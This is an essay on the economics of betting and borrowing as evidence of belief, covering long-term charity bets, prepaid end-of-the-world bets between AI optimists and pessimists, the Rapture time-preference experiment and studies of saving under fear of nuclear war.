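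Long Bets, a site that the Long Now Foundation launched in 2002, removes the risk by taking the money at the start. WIRED's *Wanna Bet* (2002) explained that both bettors donate their stakes and each names a charity. The site's rules require even odds. The foundation invests the money, keeps half of the growth, and gives everything else to the winner's charity.

The investor Warren Buffett used the site to bet Protégé Partners, an investment firm, that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years. The prize was $1 million. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* recounts that Ted Seides of Protégé conceded in May 2017. Buffett did not have to chase him for the money. To offset the lost interest, each side had bought Treasury bonds for about $318,000 that would pay $500,000 after ten years, according to Buffett's 2017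 letter to shareholders.

When the winnings go to charity, losing may not hurt the bettor. Suppose Erik was going to give 1,000 dollars to his favorite charity anyway, and thinks a dollar given to his opponent's charity does half as much good. If he bets the money and wins, his charity gets 2,000 dollars. If he loses, the other charity gets 2,000, which he values as much as the 1,000 he would have given to his own. Since he thinks neither outcome is worse than not betting, he would accept the bet at even money however unlikely he thought he was to win. Buffett and Seides both had professional reputations at stake, which probably gave them more reason to bet carefully than the money did.

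### Wording and judges

A foundation can hold the stakes for decades, but someone still has to decide who won. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 on Long Bets that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the effects of an attack. Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020. Rees had won if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan and lost if people caught it from animals, but nobody could establish which had happened. In June 2021, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021) discussed whether it was time to decide a winner.

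In 2022 the two men agreed on a rule for settling the bet. According to Ridley's *Wuhan wager*, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a lab leak was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they borrowed the rule from the forecasting site Metaculus to rescue their "too-vague-to-settle bet". The list included the World Health Organization and the Chinese agency, and Ridley thought that none of the eleven would commit itself. Weeks before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he expected to win, even though he now put the chance of a lab leak at 60% and so, by his own estimate, had probably been wrong. Rees also thought the odds had tilted toward a lab leak. In his letter, which appears to be the latest public word on the settlement, Pinker treats the bet as won and grants that this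 doesn't resolve the scientific question.

Suppose someone shares Pinker's 60% estimate that the virus leaked from a lab. She thinks there is a 5% chance that two agencies will say so in time if it did leak, and no chance if it didn't. She should pay at most 3 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Rees wins. An onlooker who took that price as her probability of a lab leak would underestimate it by a factor of twenty.

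Bettors can avoid such surprises by choosing at the outset something easy to check. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, favored a natural origin of COVID-19. He bet that two years of new evidence would not turn polls of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, toward a lab leak. The polls barely moved, and he reports in the blog's *Open Thread 446* that he won $250,000. The outcome was clear, but it showed only what forecasters thought. He also kept the terms secret for the two years to avoid influencing them.

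Caplan took a different approach in a twenty-year bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who suspects that AI will transform the world economy for better or worse. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output, adjusted for inflation, is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it in any year through 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. These stakes imply a 17% probability that Karnofsky wins. To quadruple by 2044, output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year.

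Caplan will also judge whether it is "plausible" that output crossed either threshold, and he has promised to count production that official statistics miss, such as goods that autonomous AI systems make in outer space. If Karnofsky thought that Caplan had a one in ten chance of wrongly denying him a win, his break-even probability would rise only from 16.7% to 18.5%. But the "plausible" standard helps Karnofsky, because he can win without proving that output crossed a threshold.

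The terms also cancel the payment if either man dies before the bet is resolved, although a winner is still declared. Suppose Karnofsky gives a boom a 12% chance and a collapse an 8% chance, and thinks a collapse would have a 50% chance of killing one of them. Leaving ordinary deaths aside, he would collect in 16% of cases, pay in 80%, and do neither in 4%. On average he would break even, although he thinks he has a 20% chance of being right.

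### From a price or a stake to a belief

The interest a bettor gives up is easier to correct for than the other defects. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere but pays 20 cents for a ten-year Yes ticket she means to keep, she must give the event at least a 30% chance. Her purchase is therefore stronger evidence of confidence in the event than the price suggests. A refusal to buy is weaker evidence of doubt, because anyone who gives the event less than a 30% chance would buy neither Yes nor No at that price. The correction fails if she can resell the ticket, since she may care only about what other people will pay for it next year.

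Doubts about payment also make an honest bettor's acceptance stronger evidence of his confidence, because he accepts knowing he may not be paid if he wins. How much stronger depends on how far he trusts his opponent, which he may never have told anyone. If he won't pay when he loses, his acceptance is very weak evidence. Having a third party hold the stakes protects both sides, but they again lose the interest on their money.

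The odds a bettor accepts depend on the ruling he expects. When the wording is loose or the judge has an interest, an onlooker may not know whether those odds overstate or understate how likely the bettor thinks the event is. To work that out, the onlooker has to know what the bettor thinks of the judge. We know what Rees and Pinker believed in 2024 about Wuhan because Ridley asked them.

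## Bets with people who expect the world to end

Unlike Rees and Pinker, someone who bets that the world will end can't expect to be around to argue about who won. Any winnings would be worthless to her by then, so her opponent has to pay her first. In a prepaid bet, the optimist, who expects the world to continue, gives money now to the pessimist, who expects it to end. If the world still exists on an agreed date, the pessimist pays back more than she received. If it doesn't, she has had the use of the money in the meantime.

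Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that betting on the end of the world is "easy" if the bet is prepaid, and he has now done it twice. But a prepaid bet looks a lot like a loan, so onlookers can learn much less from it than they might hope.

### Paying the pessimist first

Yudkowsky proposed a bet of this kind in 2007, ten years before he made one with Caplan. He wanted a prediction market on the date of an apocalypse, which for him included a benign takeover by superhuman machines as well as plagues and wars. A market can't sell a contract that pays only if the market no longer exists, so he suggested betting on when the stakes would become worthless. Suppose one man thinks gold will lose all its value in 2020 and another thinks it will happen in 2030. The second man pays the first an ounce a year from 2010 to 2020, and then the first pays the second two ounces a year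 until 2030. Whoever is right about the date comes out ahead.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that such bets would only reveal interest rates. An interest rate reflects both how much people prefer to have things sooner and how likely they think it is that anyone will have to keep a promise. Hanson saw no easy way to separate the two. Another reader pointed out that an old man who doesn't care about his heirs would happily take gold now and owe it later because he expects to die himself, whether or not he expects everyone else to.

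Yudkowsky tried to save the idea by suggesting that the contract could bind people's estates, and that traders who were actually thinking about superhuman machines might arrive at a different interest rate from the bond market's. Hanson answered that traders would think about whatever helped them estimate the price. Yudkowsky eventually added a note to his proposal conceding that Hanson had shown why it wouldn't work, and in 2012 he wrote that he should have admitted this straight away.

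He was responding to a new version of the idea by the economist Garett Jones, published by Econlib (2012). Jones called it an "uninsurance policy", since the pessimist collects the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. His pessimist thinks US Treasury bonds will be worthless in a dozen years, and someone who disagrees gives her one dollar today. Jones thought she would have to promise about two dollars in return if she could offer collateral, which the other person could take if she didn't pay, and perhaps four if she couldn't. He concluded that her obstacle is her own trustworthiness, not the apocalypse. Over twelve years, the two promises amount to annual interest of 5.9% and 12.2%. A lender who finds them equally attractive must think he has only an even chance of being repaid without collateral.

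### The bets people have made

Yudkowsky therefore knew the objection well when he took Caplan's 100 dollars in January 2017. Most of the terms in Caplan's announcement define what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth at the start of 2030, or if somebody deliberately uses an AI to destroy the world. Yudkowsky's debt passes to his main heir only if the heir inherits more than 200 dollars.

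Yudkowsky explained his motive for the best-known bet on the end of the world in a comment under its announcement. He had just lost two large bets, Caplan had never lost one, and he thought it would be useful to have Caplan's winning streak on the side of human survival. He also had Caplan announce a strong preference for the world not being destroyed. He wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", although readers might infer something from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

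The largest of these bets had more practical aims. Vasco Grilo had given most of his donations to a fund that works mainly on AI safety, but had come to think that animal charities did more good. He looked for someone very worried about AI and found Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Grilo (2024) describes their agreement in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo sent 10,000 euros to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn will pay 20,000 euros, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization he names, probably a charity for farmed animals.

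Grilo guesses that the risk of human extinction is about one in ten million a year. But Colbourn thought that AI with general human abilities was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom. He wanted money for PauseAI while it could still help, and wanted people to see how serious he was.

In March 2025 Colbourn made a similar arrangement with another donor, who gave $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people are alive on each date. They drew it up as a conditional gift, hoping it would be easier to enforce than a wager. The interest rate after inflation is about 21% a year.

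Caplan announced the latest bet, with Colbourn, in *Bet On It* on 21 April 2026. Caplan paid Colbourn 250 dollars and will get back 500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030. He wrote that only Yudkowsky had previously tried to make this bet with him, though Colbourn had complained two years earlier that he couldn't get Caplan interested.

In the three main bets the pessimist owes double the money after inflation, so the real interest rate depends only on how long she has. If a pessimist receives a sum *L* now and owes *R* after *T* years, and she treats a dollar due later as worth less by a real rate *r* each year, she breaks even when the probability of doom is

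*p* = 1 − *L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ / *R*.

| Bet | Years | Real interest rate | Implied probability if *r* is 0% | If *r* is 2% | If *r* is 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13.0 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 0% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 39% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.7 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 39% |

Depending on how he values money in 2030, Yudkowsky could have accepted the bet while believing that the chance of doom was at least 50%, at least 35%, or zero.

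Caplan says that Colbourn accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky. The date and the doubling are the same, but a pessimist needs to expect a much higher yearly risk of doom to break even on the later bet. With no discounting, that risk is about 5% on the 2017 terms and about 17% on the 2026 terms. Caplan argues that AI has advanced so quickly since 2017 that pessimists should find his defeat even more foreseeable now. That may be so, but the yearly risk they need to break even is more than three times as high as it was in 2017.

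### Why the probabilities cancel

The percentages in the table apply when the pessimist's only alternative to the bet is doing nothing. Usually she could also borrow money, and the optimist could lend or invest it. When they compare the bet with these alternatives, the probability of doom no longer affects which option is better.

Start with the optimist. He thinks the world will survive with probability *s*, and that if it does, the pessimist will pay him with probability *k*. The bet gives him an average of *skR*. If he invested *L* at a real return *r* instead, he would have *L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ after *T* years, but he could spend it only if the world survived, so on average it is worth *sL*(1 + *r*)ᵀ to him. The bet is better if

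*skR* > *sL*(1 + *r*)ᵀ,

and *s* appears on both sides. What is left is *kR* > *L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ.

Now suppose the pessimist thinks the world will survive with probability *t*, and that a bank would lend her the same sum at a real interest rate *i*. She would have to repay the bank only if the world survived, just as with the bet. The bet is cheaper for her if *tR* < *tL*(1 + *i*)ᵀ, and again the probability cancels. Both of them therefore gain from the bet when

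*L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ / *k* < *R* < *L*(1 + *i*)ᵀ.

The bet is worthwhile for the optimist only if it returns more than his own investments would, after allowing for the chance that he isn't paid, and for the pessimist only if it gives her better terms than a bank loan. Neither condition depends on how likely anyone thinks the world is to end.

For example, Fay takes 100 dollars from Gus and will owe him 200 in ten years if the world survives. *Loans are bets on doom* shows that this is the same as a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest due at the end. If a bank would charge her 6%, she would owe it 179 dollars, so she should borrow from the bank instead. This is true whether she thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 99%, because the bank loan saves her 21 dollars if the world survives, and she repays neither lender if it ends. If the bank would charge 9%, she would owe it 237 dollars, so she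 should take the bet, again whatever she believes. Gus could earn 5% a year elsewhere and have 163 dollars after ten years, so he should bet if he thinks Fay is at least 81% likely to pay him if the world survives.

Gus can't find out how sure she is of doom by offering tougher terms. If he asks for 1,000 dollars instead of 200, she will refuse however sure she is, because she can still get 100 dollars from the bank on better terms. A pessimist who can borrow freely will name roughly her bank's interest rate, just as the investor who could trade freely on a market crash would quote the market's odds whatever probability she gave the crash.

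The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on the 2017 announcement, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The only difference he could see was the public debate, and he thought that might be reason enough to make the bet. Caplan wrote in the announcement that he saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates above that were very unlikely, but far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

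Grilo, the optimist in the bet, compared it with keeping his money in a fund of global shares. He assumes a real return of 5% a year, which would turn 10,000 euros into about 12,000 over 3.67 years. The bet would give him 20,000, so he concluded that it was worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn owed. He left out his estimate that extinction has a one in ten million chance each year, without remarking on it, but including it wouldn't have changed the 60%. Even if he had thought there was a 50% chance of extinction by 2028, he would have had to halve the value of both the bet and his shares, so he would still have needed the same percentage.

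One small bet partly escapes this problem. A reader of the 2017 announcement wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky ten dollars in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him 1,000 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligent AI without human values and the world survived it. Unlike a loan, which comes due whenever the world survives, this debt comes due only if somebody builds such an AI and the world survives. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will build one. Leaving interest aside, she would do better to borrow ten dollars from a bank unless she thought the AI, if built, was at least 99.7% likely to destroy the world. Although only ten dollars changed hands at the start, accepting the bet expressed a very strong belief, if Yudkowsky took it seriously and if 1,000 dollars would still be worth something to him in such a world.

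### When the probabilities come back

If Fay has no savings and can't borrow, her decision depends on how likely she thinks doom is, because she would be taking 100 dollars now in exchange for owing 200 in ten years if the world survives. If a dollar is worth the same to her at both dates, she should accept when she thinks doom is at least 50% likely. But people who can't borrow often need money badly. If a dollar now is worth one and a half times as much to her as a dollar in ten years, she should accept at 25%. If it is worth twice as much, as it might be to a poor medical student, she should accept even if she is sure that the world will survive.

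Spending savings is much like borrowing from a bank. Suppose Fay has 100 dollars earning a real 2%. Spending it now would leave her 129 dollars poorer in thirteen years if the world survives, while the 2017 bet would leave her 200 dollars poorer. She loses nothing either way if the world ends, so she should spend her own money first, and a prepaid bet can only help once she has run out. A reader of Grilo's post commented that what matters to the pessimist is how much she gets to spend before the end, but people keep looking at how much she has in the bank.

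The probabilities also matter when someone is actually choosing between using money now and using it later. Grilo estimated that the bet would add about 8,000 euros to his donations compared with giving 10,000 euros to animals straight away. This is 90% of the 20,000 he hoped to receive, minus the 10,000 he paid. On this comparison, the bet is worthwhile only if the world has at least a 56% chance of surviving, since otherwise the later 18,000 would be worth less on average than 10,000 now. So if Grilo would otherwise have donated the money at once, the bet shows that he thinks survival is more likely than not. This is a very loose bound, since he puts the yearly risk at one in ten million.

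Colbourn said that 10,000 dollars for PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more to him than 19,000 dollars at the end of 2027. Grilo calculated that Colbourn's expected gain was zero, because he gained 10,000 dollars and had a 50% chance of losing 20,000. Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so on these figures he expected to lose slightly. The result depends heavily on the probability of extinction. At 10%, he would expect to pay 18,000 dollars.

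Colbourn also gave a financial reason for the bet. He holds cryptocurrency and shares in start-up companies, which he expected to more than double in value over the period if the world survived, and the bet let him support PauseAI without selling any of them. Someone who expects to more than double his money by 2028 can gain by borrowing 10,000 euros and repaying 20,000, even if he thinks extinction is impossible. An onlooker who knew only the terms of the bet might therefore mistake confidence in investments for a belief that extinction is likely.

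The terms don't distinguish between expecting doom and expecting good fortune either. *Loans are bets on doom* notes that someone who expects a utopia in which money has no use should be just as keen to take money now and owe it later. If the utopia arrived, she would technically lose the bet and have to pay, but the money would be useless to her.

### Collateral

The optimist will want some assurance that the pessimist can pay. The safest arrangement is for the pessimist to hand the repayment to a third party on the day she makes the bet, but then the bet no longer gives her extra money to spend before the world ends. If Fay has to lock up 200 dollars to receive 100, she has 100 dollars less to spend in the meantime, so the bet leaves her worse off even if she is right.

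Letting her earn interest on the money reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. At a real 2%, she would need to lock up 155 dollars to have 200 after thirteen years, so if the world ended, she would have had 55 dollars less to spend than if she hadn't bet. If both of them can earn the same return, any bet worth the optimist's while requires her to lock up more than she receives. He could get *L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ by investing, so he wants more than that, and to guarantee it she has to set aside more than *L* today. Even if he asked for exactly *L*(1 + *r*)ᵀ, she would have to set aside all 100 dollars he gave her.

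Yudkowsky objected that Colbourn could donate the money to PauseAI now instead of locking up twice the sum, which he would never see again if he was right. A reader of Grilo's post repeated the objection. Colbourn replied that he gave humanity about a 50% chance of getting through the next five years, so he meant to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway. This partly answers the objection, since a pessimist who isn't certain has reason to keep some savings. But it doesn't explain why he should owe 20,000 euros for a donation he could have made from those savings for less, unless he was right about how fast his savings would grow.

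A house makes better collateral than cash. A commenter on Jones's proposal observed that a person who mortgages her home gets the money and still has somewhere to live until the apocalypse. If the world doesn't end, the lender can take the house. Colbourn was willing to pledge a rental house he owned, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court wouldn't enforce such a contract. He couldn't borrow against the house from a bank either, because he had no steady income. That left loans against his cryptocurrency, which required him to pledge more than he borrowed and would go wrong if prices fell sharply.

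A pessimist can also repay from her future wages, which she can't spend in advance however sure she is that the world will end. This is why nobody worried much about collateral for Yudkowsky's debt of 200 dollars, which he can presumably repay in 2030 even if he has spent everything else by then. Wages are less help in repaying 250,000 dollars, the most that Colbourn offered to bet.

Without collateral, the optimist has to rely on the pessimist's character and plans, and a sincere pessimist may not plan to have the money to repay him. If Fay is 99% sure that the world will end before the debt is due, she has almost no reason to save for it. She also has little reason to protect her reputation if she expects to need it for only a few years. One reader of Grilo's post said he was considering such bets, but thought it would be irrational for anyone to accept one from him in good faith. So the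 more firmly someone believes in doom, the higher the interest rate an optimist should demand, because this risk adds to the ordinary trouble of collecting from people who lose. A pessimist who gives the world an even chance is safer to bet with, because she has to plan for survival too.

Grilo was fairly relaxed about this. He thought Colbourn's fears wouldn't change much by 2028, and Colbourn's altruism reassured him. It also helped that the money would have gone to a charity even if Colbourn never paid, and that Grilo was used to giving away several thousand dollars a year.

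### Whether a refusal is telling

Caplan says he has never met a pessimist about AI who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his last years. Whether pessimists actually borrow or stop saving is a separate question, and a better test than the bet. If a pessimist can borrow at 8% and Caplan wants 21%, she should turn him down and borrow from someone else. Caplan can conclude from her refusal only that she has a cheaper source of money or doesn't want any.

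Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, didn't want to bet on it. In 2020 he gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the world would pass a point of no return after which nobody could prevent a catastrophe. Money would be worth almost nothing to him after that point, so he concluded that no odds could make a bet on AI better than a low-interest loan, even if the other side paid first. He had already made a bet of this kind and considered it worse than borrowing. He didn't need a loan either, because he had enough money to continue his research and small sums wouldn't help him do more good.

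Kokotajlo wanted knowledge, and help from capable people who shared his goals. Most of those people expected advanced AI to take longer and were working on other things. So he suggested a different bet: they would act as if his dates were right for five years, and after that he would act as if theirs were. This would give him something he valued before the point of no return. Such a bet seems very hard to enforce, and it is hard to say how many hours of research at one date are a fair exchange for hours at another. But it is probably closer to what a worried researcher would want to win.

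His point of no return also causes a problem with the wording of the usual bet. Suppose it comes in 2028 and everyone dies in 2033. Under Caplan's terms, the pessimist has to pay in 2030 because people are still alive. She publicly loses the bet, although she was right about the catastrophe and roughly right about the date. A pessimist who worries about this should ask for a later date or refuse the bet.

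The optimists have been reluctant too. Before he met Grilo, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering on social media to take any sum up to 250,000 dollars and repay double in five years. The only person to accept put up about 30 dollars. Almost everybody else who saw the offer probably doubted that a stranger would pay them, didn't want to tie up their money, or never gave it much thought, rather than expecting to be dead in five years. Pessimists can have equally ordinary reasons for refusing a bet, so a refusal doesn't show what someone secretly believes. After Grilo's post appeared, several of its readers offered to bet against Colbourn, one for a six-figure sum, and Colbourn reported that guaranteeing the payment was proving difficult.

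### Betting for attention

Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Grilo's post, called it a bad bet for Colbourn whatever he believed. Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000 euros, given it to PauseAI, and repaid about 15,000 in four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him, and that the crypto-backed loans he could get were already at about 10% and might go above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed less than 17,000. He also said he meant the bet mainly as a signal. He wanted to back his view with money, and he wanted people who dismissed the danger to do the same. If the attention persuaded even one more person to take the risk as seriously as he did, he would count that as a win.

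One reader thought it slightly harmful for people to present a bet as a statement of belief when they expect to lose money on it and make up the loss in publicity. He thought the investor Balaji Srinivasan's bet that bitcoin would reach a million dollars within 90 days was far worse, and he gave Colbourn credit for being open about what he was doing. Another reader agreed that using bets as signals makes them less useful for finding out what people really think. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, because he saw a 50% chance of not having to repay and hoped his investments would do well.

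The critics are right that publicity makes the bet harder to interpret, but without publicity there might be no bet. By Stein-Perlman's figures, Colbourn will pay about 5,000 euros more than he would have paid for a loan, but only if the world survives. A man who gives the world a 50% chance of surviving expects this to cost him 2,500 euros. A man who privately thinks there is no danger, and only wants to help PauseAI, expects it to cost the full 5,000. If the publicity is worth 3,000 euros to each of them, only the first will bet, so onlookers can tell them apart. If it is worth nothing, both will take a loan instead, and if it is worth 6,000, both will bet. Belief affects the decision only when the publicity is worth between 2,500 and 5,000 euros, and a campaigner may not know himself what it is worth to him, let alone tell his readers.

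Colbourn thought the signal would be stronger if he bet against someone from the other side. He said he had originally meant the bet for enemies, such as people who want AI development to go faster, and not for Grilo, who like him is an effective altruist, part of a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation. Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, was a much more suitable opponent, but the stake fell to 250 dollars. If Colbourn could have borrowed that sum at a real interest rate of 10% a year, he would have owed about 356 dollars in 2030 instead of 500. The bet therefore cost him an extra 144 dollars, payable only if the world survives, and got him an announcement on a well-known economist's blog. A campaigner would probably have thought that cheap even if he expected the world to survive.

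## Whether saving, borrowing and bond prices reveal expected catastrophe

A pessimist can privately stop saving, run up debts or sell her bonds. Since she gets no publicity for these choices, they ought to be better evidence of her beliefs than a bet on a blog. But it is hard to find out what people do with their money and to rule out ordinary reasons for doing it.

### Five dollars before the Rapture

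Harold Camping, the president of the Christian radio network Family Radio, taught that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. The saved would rise to heaven, and everyone else would live through five months of horror until God destroyed the world in October. The network spent tens of millions of dollars advertising the date. Camping's followers said they believed that money would be useless after that date, which gave economists a rare chance to study whether people's financial choices reveal an expected catastrophe.

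For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on two Sundays that May. They offered people 5 dollars immediately or a larger sum in four weeks, after the predicted date. Each person looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from 1 to 500 dollars and circled every amount she would rather have in four weeks than 5 dollars now. Coin tosses determined whether her answers would count. If they did, the researchers drew a ball. If she had circled the amount on it, she got a post-dated check for that amount, and otherwise she got 5 dollars immediately. Her answers didn't affect the draw, so she did best by circling exactly the amounts she preferred to 5 dollars now. The smallest of these is her cutoff.

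The researchers offered the same choice to Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect a Judgment Day but believe nobody can know when. The median cutoff among the 29 Adventists was 7 dollars. Of the 23 Family Radio members, 22 refused every delayed payment up to 500 dollars, and the other had a cutoff of 200 dollars.

The Adventists' answers measure ordinary impatience, along with any doubt that a stranger's check will clear. If 7 dollars in four weeks is worth 5 now, a later dollar is worth 5/7 of a present one. Suppose a Family Radio member is just as impatient and gives the world a probability *p* of carrying on as usual. A later sum *V* is then worth (5/7)*pV* to her, which equals 5 dollars now when *p* = 7/*V*. Someone who refuses 500 dollars must put *p* below 7/500, or 1.4%, so her probability for the Rapture is at least 98.6%. For the member who wanted 200 dollars, the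 same calculation gives 96.5%. The bound changes little if ordinary impatience is measured by the Adventists' average cutoff, which a few high answers pulled up to about 20 dollars. Refusing 500 dollars then still implies a probability of at least 96%.

Most Adventists had their own fears about the end of the world, and on average they gave about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime. Because this belief had no date attached, it had no visible effect on their choices. Spread evenly over forty years, a 40% chance is roughly 0.1% in any four weeks, which should raise a $7 cutoff by less than a cent.

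Their impatience also looks odd because a person who wants 7 dollars in a month instead of 5 today is asking for 40% interest in four weeks, far more than a credit card charges. People evidently answered without thinking about what else they could do with their money, and the experiment depended on their doing so. A follower who thought the world had an even chance of surviving and could borrow 20 dollars until June should have chosen the 500 dollars and borrowed the 20, by the same arithmetic that makes a prepaid bet equivalent to a loan.

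The sample was tiny and partly self-selected. About half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some thought the draw was too much like gambling, or like work on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may have stayed out. The researchers also dropped four of the 27 people they surveyed at the Bible study: a mother and daughter who had discussed the answers, and two visitors who weren't members.

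The stakes were modest too. A complete skeptic who circled everything above 5 dollars could expect about 79 dollars if his answers counted. The chance of that was 6% in one group and 50% in the other, so pretending to believe would have cost him less than 5 dollars on average in the first group and about 37 in the second. Family Radio members answered much the same in both groups, but there were so few of them that only a very large difference would have been detectable. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from testing whether anyone would have turned down 5 million dollars.

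The researchers kept the answers private so that nobody would refuse the money to impress a neighbor. But Camping's followers believed that God saves only people with complete faith, and they presumably believed He would know their answers. A follower with some doubts might have refused the 500 dollars to avoid admitting them to God.

Even so, the members had said in the survey that they were certain, and their choices were consistent with that. Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) conclude in the journal version, *The economics of faith*, that the beliefs were extreme and sincere. The experiment is probably the best evidence anyone has that a group of people sincerely expected the end of the world, but it gave other people no reason to expect it too. When the predicted hour passed and nothing happened, followers on an online forum proposed midnight in Jerusalem instead, and then allowed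 another hour for daylight saving time. On 23 May Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 98.6% scores −4.3 when the event doesn't happen, while a forecast of 50% scores −0.7.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war was far more common than fear of the Rapture, but it wasn't tied to a specific date. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told the pollster Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least 50% likely. By 1989 the figure had fallen to 29%. If people took their own estimates seriously, they should have saved less when they were most afraid.

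The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this effect several times. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added measures of the perceived threat to a standard equation for American saving, but did not consider the results conclusive. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared nineteen rich countries in the early 1980s. With other influences held constant, the private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 points higher.

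Slemrod's estimate seems too large. The share of frightened Americans in Gallup's polls fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989. The two surveys used different questions, but at Slemrod's rate a drop of that size would have raised American saving by more than 9% of income. American households instead saved less at the end of the decade than at the beginning. The nineteen countries also differ in many other ways, and a few with calm populations and high saving could account for most of the pattern.

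Surveys of individuals avoid some of this. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, had increased their saving less, and planned to save less. This remained true after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The results are reasonable evidence that people who profess more fear save less, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. A person who feels that life is out of control may both fear war and save less, and a few survey questions about personality won't entirely capture that feeling.

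The sizes also suggest that people didn't act on the numbers they gave pollsters. An even chance of dying within ten years should halve the value of a dollar saved for use in ten years. It is hard to believe that half the country was planning on that basis while it kept paying into pensions. Some respondents may have expected a world war they would survive, in which case savings would still have been useful.

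People do respond to a threat when it is personal and the evidence for it is good. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who reviewed the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023, cite a study from Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy. In another Malawian experiment, people who had underestimated their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them the true figure. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies don't concern extinction, but they do show that people plan according to how long they expect to live.

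Some AI pessimists say they do the same. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if anyone was still alive. His answer shows why such behavior is hard to interpret, since people may see little use for a pension whether they expect machines to provide for them or to kill them.

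### How much a pessimist should borrow

Caplan expects sincere pessimists to go further and borrow heavily. How much they should borrow depends on the interest rate and the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe in a given year if it hasn't happened before then.

Helen earns the same amount every year and would like to spend about the same amount every year if she thought the world was safe and money earned no interest. She can borrow at a real interest rate *i*. Each dollar she borrows today costs her 1 + *i* next year, but only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − *h*. Borrowing a little is worthwhile if (1 + *i*)(1 − *h*) is less than 1, or

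*h* > *i* / (1 + *i*).

At 8% interest, she should borrow only if the hazard rate is above 7.4% a year, and on a credit card at 20%, only if it is above 16.7%. If she can earn 2% after inflation on savings, she should save only if the hazard rate is below 2%.

Between 2% and 7.4% a year, Helen should therefore do neither and simply spend what she earns. Over ten years, these hazard rates add up to an 18% and a 54% chance of catastrophe. Somebody who thinks the world has a one in three chance of ending within a decade would count as an extreme pessimist almost anywhere, and yet the sensible response is to stop paying into her pension and not take out a loan. That is roughly what Soares describes. (Ordinary impatience shifts both limits down, and the prospect of retirement gives her an extra reason to save.)

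Caplan's case is stronger against someone more pessimistic. Suppose Helen thinks the world has a 20% chance of ending each year, and each doubling of her spending is worth the same to her. She earns 50,000 dollars a year and can borrow as much as she likes at 8%. Ignoring retirement and her own death, she should spend 135,000 dollars in the first year and then reduce her spending by 13.6% each year. If the world still existed after ten years, she would be living on 31,000 dollars a year, and after twenty on 7,000, with the rest of her income going to the bank. She thinks she has about a 1% chance of having to live through that twentieth year.

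No bank will lend her anything like that much. In the first year alone, she would need an unsecured loan of 85,000 dollars on top of her earnings. Credit limits explain why pessimists don't borrow on this scale, but not why a pessimist who could borrow 20,000 dollars at 8% wouldn't do so.

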